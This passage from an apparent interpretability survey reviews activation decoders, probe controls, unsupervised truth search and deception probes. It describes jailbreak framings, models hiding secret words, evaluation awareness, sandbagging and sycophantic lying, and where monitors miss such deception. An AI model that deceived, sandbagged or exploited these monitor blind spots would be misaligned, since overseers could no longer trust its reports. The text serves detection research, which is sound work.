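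*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added two kinds of training data. The first consists of seven existing classification datasets, rephrased as yes-or-no questions. In the second, the decoder receives up to 20 consecutive activations and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. These labels come from the text, so there is no limit on their number. The full mixture had about a million examples.

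Their decoders, called activation oracles, add the activation after the second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ z/‖z‖,

where h is the decoder's own vector at the placeholder. The added vector always has the same length as h, so activations from different layers arrive at a comparable strength. However, z and 2z become indistinguishable, and the oracle can't read a concept that only the activation's length carries.

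Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed a hidden, encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. The oracles' training data included no activations from fine-tuned models.

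LatentQA's questions are often about prompt details that an activation may not contain, which could train a decoder to guess. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) replaced them with questions about how the subject model's reasoning would continue, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. This and other changes raised the average score on the paper's benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

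They also trained oracles on single narrow tasks. These consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them, so an oracle's main advantage is that it can answer questions for which nobody has collected labels. Even then, its yes-or-no answers may need a better threshold. On one test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle was right only half the time because it kept defaulting to "no", although the relative probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.83. Choosing a better threshold would require labelled examples, as it does for a probe.

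### Predictive concept decoders

An oracle's answer gives no indication of which part of the activation produced it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this by placing a narrow bottleneck between the activation and the decoder. An encoder scores the activation against 32,768 learned directions, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

z′ = E · TopK(Wz + b).

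Each row of W is a reading direction, and the matrix E turns the scores that are kept into a vector for the decoder. The encoder never receives the question, so the 16 active concepts have to work for any question. An automated system wrote a description of each concept, so a person can inspect the concepts behind an answer.

Training has two stages:

1. The encoder and decoder train together on web text, cut into passages with three parts of 16 tokens each. The subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes the first two parts. The encoder receives the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third.
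2. The encoder stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about what the subject model assumes about a user, such as their job or marital status. The labels come from the subject model's behaviour. The dataset includes only conversations in which its answers to several questions fit the same assumption.

The second stage is unusual because its labels describe what the model assumes, which may differ from the truth about the user.

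Huang and colleagues tested the decoder in three situations, starting with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. They applied three jailbreaks to 50 harmful acts and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the jailbreak presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful act 50% of the time. Every other method, including a LatentQA decoder and asking the subject model itself, scored below 30%. When the jailbreak split the request into separate words, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the score, so the bottleneck's 16 concepts must have left out useful information.

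In the second test, Huang and colleagues prompted the subject model for a large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". They used 50 such questions and sampled ten answers to each. Answers from the decoder without its bottleneck revealed the shortcut most often, closely followed by those from LatentQA. The subject model's own answers, when it was asked directly, revealed the shortcut much less often and tended to give an invented, clever method instead. With the bottleneck, the decoder had a nontrivial score only after training on 72 million tokens, the largest amount tested.

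The third test used 58 concepts, such as oceans and denim. For each one, Huang and colleagues subtracted the activations for an unrelated paragraph from those for a paragraph about the concept. They added the difference to the subject model's activations while that model processed the message "Hi." The decoder named the added concept much more often than LatentQA or the subject model did. But the most relevant dictionary entries from a standard sparse autoencoder matched the concept more often than those from the new encoder.

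The third test is the most convincing, because nothing in "Hi." suggests denim. In the other two, the activations came from prompts that contained the harmful request or the shortcut, so the decoder could have succeeded by recovering the prompt.

The bottleneck allows some checking of the decoder's explanations. When the subject model refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder attributed about half the refusals to legal liability. In 48 of 50 refusals, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentions legal contexts. But the description also mentions full stops, so the concept may have been active for reasons unrelated to law.

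### Natural language autoencoders

All these decoders need training answers from somewhere. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use the activation itself as the label. A verbaliser V receives one activation and writes a description of a few hundred words. A reconstructor R receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared error,

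E‖z − R(V(z))‖²,

with every activation scaled to length 1. Anthropic explains the reasoning behind this: nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly, but anyone can check whether it leads back to the activation. The verbaliser takes no question. To use it as an identifier, a person or another model looks for the answer in the description.

Both parts begin as copies of the subject model. They first train on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of short texts, where V learns to produce the summary from the activation and R learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, R's reconstructions typically explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. In the second stage, V writes several descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward for those from which R reconstructs the activation more accurately, while R continues to train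 on V's descriptions. A penalty limits how far V drifts from readable text. The second stage raised the explained variance to 60–80%.

The method can suggest questions that researchers had not thought to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

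Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, none of the model's outputs stated this suspicion. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. Because a single mention is enough to flag a transcript, the rates depend on the number of tokens sampled. They are more useful for comparing evaluations than for estimating how strongly the model suspects a test.

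### Answers from the text or from the decoder's own knowledge

Suppose the subject model processes a sentence about Japan, and the decoder correctly answers "the yen" to a question about currency. The subject model may have represented the yen, or the decoder may have recovered the word "Japan" from the activation and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. Researchers call recovering the input text inversion. Language models are almost surely injective, so their activations contain enough information for inversion, and training an oracle to predict nearby tokens teaches it to do this.

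In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on six kinds of fact, including currencies and athletes' sports. A LatentQA decoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 64%, and so did the same language model when given the original text and no activations. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answering the questions from its reconstructions also gave 64%. These results don't prove that the decoder relied on the text, but they show that success on such questions is no evidence against that possibility.

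A better test needs facts that only the subject model has learned. Li and colleagues trained a subject model on biographies of fictional people with made-up attributes, then gave it prompts that named a person but not the attribute in question. The LatentQA decoder got every answer wrong. After they also trained a decoder on biographies of this kind, it scored 15–33% on a smaller set of possible answers, about the same as a linear probe, which scored 18–38%. This decoder still scored 12–45% when they paired it with a subject model that had never been trained on the biographies.

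Karvonen and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their version of the test, in which people's names did not reveal their attributes. Their oracles had been trained only on the original models, so the answers weren't in the oracles' weights either. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. More varied training therefore seems to help decoders read information that is in neither the prompt nor their weights, though they still miss most of it.

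Bauer and colleagues give the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and check whether its answers differ. An oracle that only recovers those tokens would answer the same way each time. Different answers could still come from recovering the earlier context, so they also tried a decoder that received the full text instead of activations. In an early run it did about as well as the oracle, though they don't consider this strong evidence. If the result holds up, an oracle could still show where the subject model stores a fact, but it would add little as a monitor, because a copy of the subject model could process the text instead.

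Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly and keeping only consistent answers removes many guesses. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times per case, and 46.6% of its answers were correct. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of the ten samples agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. The filter doesn't remove mistakes that the oracle makes every time.

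### Blind spots

A decoder can also fail to report a concept that it has received. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to give hints about a secret word such as "leaf", then trained oracles on those models' activations. An oracle trained on a model's own activations named that model's secret word only 35% of the time, compared with 94% for an oracle trained on the original model and 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets.

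A linear probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the secret word among five candidates far more often than chance, so the information had reached the oracle. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 also made the correct word more likely. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore the word because it left a trace in all the training activations but was never the answer to a training question. If so, an oracle trained on a suspicious model may be worst at finding information that is always hidden in that model's activations.

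### False descriptions that rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders are given no question, so they can't guess an answer from its wording, but their descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean royal history, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. If the activation stores only the general subject, the reconstructor may turn the right title and the wrong one into nearly the same vector, and training would then not favor the right one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) concludes that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, and that a description can pass this test while misdescribing the activation.

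Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this gap on one publicly released autoencoder, using its reconstructor as the judge. The correct description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat copies of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points), which is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true, and any errors in them would have made the judge look worse.

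In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that only about 2% had a noticeable effect on the reconstruction. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the same kind of test often missed a topic the activation was known to encode. In small synthetic experiments, the two parts also developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false statements. Larger autoencoders show little sign of such codes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

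They recommend trusting general themes over specific details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because such themes and claims were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during their training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the rate grew in open models. They slowed this growth by having the reconstructor model the whole range of activations that fit a description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* with several changes, including the use of multiple layers and positions. They also found that long training can make an autoencoder worse at some auditing tasks.

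Dingeto's remedy is to train the subject model with extra linear readers that keep chosen facts easy to decode. A separate probe later checks what the verbaliser writes about those facts. In a small language model, this probe distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. The check covers only facts chosen in advance, and one could read those facts with the probe alone.

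## Testing an identifier with controls and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually test an identifier on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training examples but aren't used to fit it. A high score on them shows that the identifier did more than memorise its training set, but not why it works.

Suppose a probe reads a word's part of speech from a language model's activations with 97% accuracy. The model may represent part of speech, or the probe may have learned during its own training that "table" is usually a noun, since the activations also identify the word. The labels may also correlate with a surface cue that the probe could use, such as the word's ending. If a probe on an untrained network does equally well, the score reflects the input rather than anything the model learned.

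### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

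They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to 10 hidden units lowered accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

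Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so probes on that layer rely more on word identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. A layer can therefore have high selectivity just because words are hard to identify from it.

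A probe that relies on word endings would do much better on real tags than on random ones, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. To rule out a particular cue, the control has to preserve that cue. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether states from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to success. A probe could do well by detecting a state's position in the text and predicting the success rate at that position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which left every position's success rate unchanged. The real probes still had a higher AUROC than this control, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

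### Description length

Accuracy doesn't record how hard a probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. One way to compute it, called the online code, works as follows:

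1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without using the activations. Each label costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block. Each label costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave it.
4. Both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and repeat with larger blocks until the receiver has all the labels.

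The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, and each probability comes from a probe that has seen only earlier blocks. The total is small if the probe becomes accurate after few examples. A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's own weights, and it gave similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large nonlinear probe:

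| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Thousands of bits, real labels | Thousands of bits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels took 75% more bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten combinations of probe size and depth at this layer. Accuracy was no higher on the real labels in eight of them, but the description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

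### Untrained networks and input-only baselines

Voita and Titov also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. On another part-of-speech dataset, a probe scored 91.3% on the word vectors alone, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first trained layer. A random layer still gives the probe some context because it mixes in information from neighbouring words. This context alone provided about two-thirds of the trained layer's improvement over the word vectors, so only the remaining third is evidence of what ELMo's upper layers learned.

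The description lengths were 462, 294 and 192 thousand bits. The random layer provided 62% of the reduction, so description length separates trained from untrained layers only a little better than accuracy does in this case.

An input-only baseline predicts labels without using the model. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) tagged words by looking them up in a dictionary made from the training labels, and got 86% of English words right. A probe's score of 90% on this task is therefore very little evidence that the model encodes the tags.

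*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* uses a stronger baseline, fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. The paper compares how much uncertainty about a word's tag remains for a probe on fastText vectors and one on BERT vectors. In English, the tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which 0.39 remain with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. BERT therefore removes 0.16 bits more than fastText, or 4.4% of the tags' entropy.

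BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits worse. BERT's vectors almost certainly determine which word is present, so they can't really contain less information than fastText's. The negative result shows how far a probe trained on limited data can fall short of the best possible probe. On a task that depends more on context, naming the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12% of the entropy.

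### Is the best probe the most accurate one?

The same paper objects to restricting probes at all. Let H_q(t | z) be a probe's average penalty in bits. This is never lower than the true conditional entropy, so

H(t) − H_q(t | z) ≤ I(t; z).

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, which is why the paper advises using the best probe available.

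The paper also criticises control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible probe for that task is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore penalises memorisation, although remembering words is a large part of knowing a language.

Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probe often labelled singular names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural. They suspect that the probe found separate signs of a plural and of a name and combined them itself, in which case the error comes from the probe rather than from ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* replies that a more accurate probe makes fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead.

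Three of the paper's researchers, including Pimentel, accepted much of the criticism of it later that year in *Pareto Probing*. They agree that choosing probes for accuracy alone reveals something about the sentence but nothing about the activations. But choosing for simplicity alone also fails. When Pimentel and colleagues allowed only very simple linear probes, vectors that only identify the word scored higher than BERT's vectors, because such probes can use little besides word identity.

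To show the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity, one study trained many probes, plotted each one's accuracy against its complexity, and kept those that no other probe beat on both. One of its measures of complexity was how well a probe could memorise shuffled training labels. The area under the resulting frontier gives each representation a single score. For parsing the full grammatical structure of English sentences, the area was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. On part-of-speech tagging, the frontiers barely separated BERT from the simpler vectors, so the choice of task can matter as much as the choice of probe.

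The trade-off still depends on how one measures complexity. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a description length depends on which probes the code treats as simple in advance, and that someone could choose the code to favour a particular probe. For a safety monitor, the original objection seems right, since the monitor only needs to be accurate and practical to run. But a claim about what a model has learned needs a probe of limited complexity and a comparison with an untrained network.

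### How many test examples are enough

A researcher who tries many identifiers and reports the best will find some that succeed by luck. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* calculates how large this effect can be when someone searches a list of concepts for the best match to a neuron. The results also cover linear probes and sparse autoencoder features. Suppose there are |C| candidate concepts and n independent test examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured accuracy is within

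r = √(log(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

of its true value, where log is the natural logarithm. The true accuracy of the chosen concept is then within 2r of the best candidate's.

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023, so the chosen concept may be up to 4.6 percentage points worse than the best one.

For AUROC, the formula has an extra factor of ρ(1 − ρ) in the denominator, where ρ is the share of examples that have the concept. If the concept appears in 1 example in 1,000, r rises from 0.023 to 0.73, which is too large to guarantee anything. Bringing r back down to 0.023 would take about ten million examples. Accuracy avoids this problem but is useless for rare concepts, because an identifier that always answers "no" would be right 99.9% of the time.

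The paper also tests whether a neuron's label is stable. It resamples the original dataset 100 times with replacement, finds the best concept for each sample, and reports the most frequent concepts until they account for 95 of the 100 runs. A neuron that gets a single concept has a more reliable label than one that gets six. The guarantee for this method assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and scores higher than every other by a clear margin.

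All these results apply only when the test examples come from the same distribution as future inputs. Familiar examples, however many, cannot show how an identifier will behave on unfamiliar ones. For example, the two rules for blue velocity agreed until the number of blue circles changed.

### Searching for truth without labels

Truth is the most studied concept in tests of how well identifiers work on unfamiliar inputs. People can label simple statements as true or false, but they would most like to use a truth identifier on statements they can't check themselves.

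Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and does the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect which word comes last. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

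[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if at least one of them is close to 0. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If the probe outputs 0.5 for every input, the first term is 0 but the second is 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so they scored both options and kept the better one.

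Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that properties other than truth can also minimize this loss. Let h be any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with value 1 for yes and 0 for no. Setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the loss 0, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0.

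The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can represent every such property, or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, then looked for a direction in the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy in classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

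A probe that only detected "Banana" could not do this, because the word appears in both texts of a pair and would push both probabilities the same way. The activations must also contain a direction along which the effect of "Banana" reverses when the answer changes, which is another exclusive-or.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of the review, and the probes learned her opinion. When the prompt only described Alice's general position, almost half the CCS probes still learned her opinion on questions about companies. This resembles the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, in which an identifier may report what a person believes instead of the facts.

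Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS gives similar predictions to principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, so the consistency condition may contribute little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS implicitly assumes truth is the most prominent feature left after the averaging step removes the difference between "Yes" and "No".

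### Negation

Probes trained with labels can also learn the wrong thing. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that some early truth probes failed on statements containing "not". Four sentences show how this can happen:

| Statement | City and country match | Contains "not" | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | yes | no |
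| Paris is not in Australia | no | yes | yes |

A probe that detects whether the city and country match is right on the first two sentences and wrong on the last two. Truth is the exclusive-or of the two middle columns, so if a layer stores only those two values along separate directions, no linear identifier is correct on all four sentences.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They trained the probes on affirmative sentences about cities and tested them on negated ones. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative sentences. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked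 on both affirmative and negated sentences.

Bürger and colleagues explained such failures in 2024 with two directions, one that reverses under negation and one that doesn't. Poulis and colleagues report that the balance between them changes with depth. At layer 7, the reversing direction explains about 38% of the variance related to truth and the other about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explains about a third, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse dominates. This supports a suggestion in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that failures under negation depend more on the model than on the type of probe. It also makes a high score on familiar sentences a poor basis for choosing a layer.

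When the model had to calculate, as with sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" or statements about how many of five cities are in Germany, truth probes worked well only at deeper layers. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the probe's direction, and sometimes helped the probe generalise to other factual statements. A probe fitted with one prompt may therefore need retesting with another.

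### One truth direction or several

If a model had a single representation of truth, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transferred between similar tasks, such as three sets of factual questions, but rarely between different kinds of task. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal. However, a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and angles between probes can also be misleading.

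In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) got better transfer. They built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these datasets worked well on the other four.

They also found a better way to predict transfer than the ordinary angle. For two probes with reading directions w₁ and w₂, they compute

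w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This predicted AUROC on new domains with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its success is not surprising. If a probe gives nearly the same scores as one trained on the new domain, it will do nearly as well there. Ordinary cosine similarity also counts differences along directions in which the activations hardly vary, and those have almost no effect on the scores.

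The same probes almost completely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model lied by giving a wrong answer to agree with a user or by playing a dishonest person as the prompt asked. When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains, it did well on every one. They conclude that directions of varying generality coexist in the model, and that training on a single domain may fail to find the general one.

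The joint probe is weaker evidence for a general concept of truth than it may appear, because a linear probe can add up several narrow features. For example, the sum of ten neurons that each respond to a breed of dog identifies dogs in general. Such a probe would succeed on every domain in its training data but could still fail on a new one. A stronger test is to leave a whole domain out of training. In that test, probes transfer between the five kinds of truth but not to lying.

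### Deception probes and deployed probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B, then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

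The result for sycophantic lies supports their caution. Ying and colleagues found that both their own truth probes and deception probes from earlier work failed on these lies. Chat training seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

Developers already run probes on deployed models, mainly to detect misuse. Google, for example, uses them to detect cyberattack requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that combines linear probes with separate classifiers. Its first stage screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more compute. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, so it wrongly refused at most 1 exchange in 2,000. Its detection rate on real traffic is harder to know, because nobody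 has a complete list of the harmful requests it missed.

A person can label misuse by reading the text, but deception is harder to label because a false statement may be an honest mistake. To tell the difference, the labeller has to know what the model believed, which is what the probe is supposed to reveal. Researchers have several workarounds, each with a weakness.

The simplest way to collect examples of lying is to instruct the model to lie. This makes the examples easy to label, but a probe trained on them may learn to detect the instruction or the role the model is playing. Such a probe could miss lies that a model tells without being told to.

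Ying and colleagues instead compared a model's answers with and without social pressure. They first asked science and mathematics questions with no extra context and treated the answers as the model's beliefs. Then they asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. They paired each lie with an honest case that had the same biography and question, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the biography. But the opinion of someone with a doctorate in mathematics is evidence about the right answer, so the model may sometimes have changed its mind rather than lied.

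People can also disagree about what counts as a lie. In the test with the dishonest character, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies, because the user had asked for false ones. On these labels, a perfect detector of factual truth would get an AUROC of 0, and a perfect detector of broken expectations would get 1. The actual AUROC was about 0.55, which fits neither description.

### Rare concepts and false alarms

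Even an accurate identifier produces mostly false alarms if the concept is rare enough. Suppose a probe catches 99% of the inputs that have a concept (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't. If 1 input in 1,000 has the concept, the results for 100,000 inputs are:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
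| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are correct, or about 9%. In general, if s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of inputs with the concept, the share of correct alarms is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

On a test set in which half the examples have the concept, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct, even though its sensitivity, false-alarm rate and AUROC would be unchanged. A developer therefore can't predict from a published score how many alarms will be worth investigating without an estimate of how common the concept is in use.

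If 1 in 1,000 inputs contains the concept, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. Checking such a low rate takes a large test set, since 1,000 inputs without the concept would produce only one false alarm on average. Alternatively, every alarm could go to a second test. If that test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 98 correct alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so 91% would be correct. However, two probes trained on the same labels are unlikely to be independent, because they will often misclassify the same inputs.

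## Testing an identifier by changing the internal state

A probe can read a concept that the model does not use, as it did with the direction of motion in LLaVA-Video. Suppose the internal state is two independent numbers, (a, b), and the later layers output b. A probe on the first coordinate reads a perfectly, but changing a does not affect the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites another real case, where a linear probe could read the moral framing of a question from a language model. The framing lay along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one that determines the model's moral judgements, and had no measurable effect on them.

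A probe's accuracy depends only on the states and the labels, so testing it on more examples can't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Changing the internal state can show this. For example, researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board and checked whether its next moves fitted the edited board.

### Ablation, steering and interchange

Ablation removes a concept from the state. For a reading direction w of length 1, the edit is

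z′ = z − (w·z)w,

which makes the score w·z′ zero for every input. If the model then does as well as before on a task that requires the concept, it probably did not rely on that direction. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the edit may have removed other things too. In the ten-cell world, setting the two blue cells to 0 erases the direction of motion, but it also erases the blue circles.

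If steering changes the output, the later layers respond to the added vector, but any vector that favours certain output words would also change the output. Steering can also produce a state that the model never produces on its own, as it did when it followed straight paths between weekdays. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the weekday experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would make the model's answers pass through their natural sequence. The search recovered the curve on which the model's own activations lie.

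An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, takes the new value from a real input. The researcher runs the model on a base input and a source input, replaces the part of the base run's state thought to hold the concept with the same part from the source run, and lets the model finish. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mentions a common argument for this method, that the copied part only takes values it would have for some real input. The combination of copied and uncopied parts may still be new to the model.

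In the object-centred model of the ten-cell world, suppose the base state is (4, 2, 1) and the source state is (7, 7, −1). Copying the third coordinate from the source into the base gives (4, 2, −1), and the model's next state is (3, 3, −1). The blue circles have moved left instead of right, and the red circle has moved right as usual. This is what should happen if the third coordinate holds the direction and the model uses it.

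The cell-by-cell model has no such coordinate. Copying cell 7 from the source would put a third blue circle in the row. No linear swap works either, even though the sum of the ten cells is a linear readout of the direction. To reverse the base, the swap has to turn 4s into 2s in whichever cells the blue circles occupy. But with a linear swap, replacing a right-moving source with a left-moving one shifts the result by the same vector for every base, wherever its blue circles are. The swap becomes possible after an alignment map converts the ten cells into blue location, red location and direction, but that map is nonlinear. A concept can therefore have a perfect linear identifier without having a linear interchange.

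### Distributed alignment search

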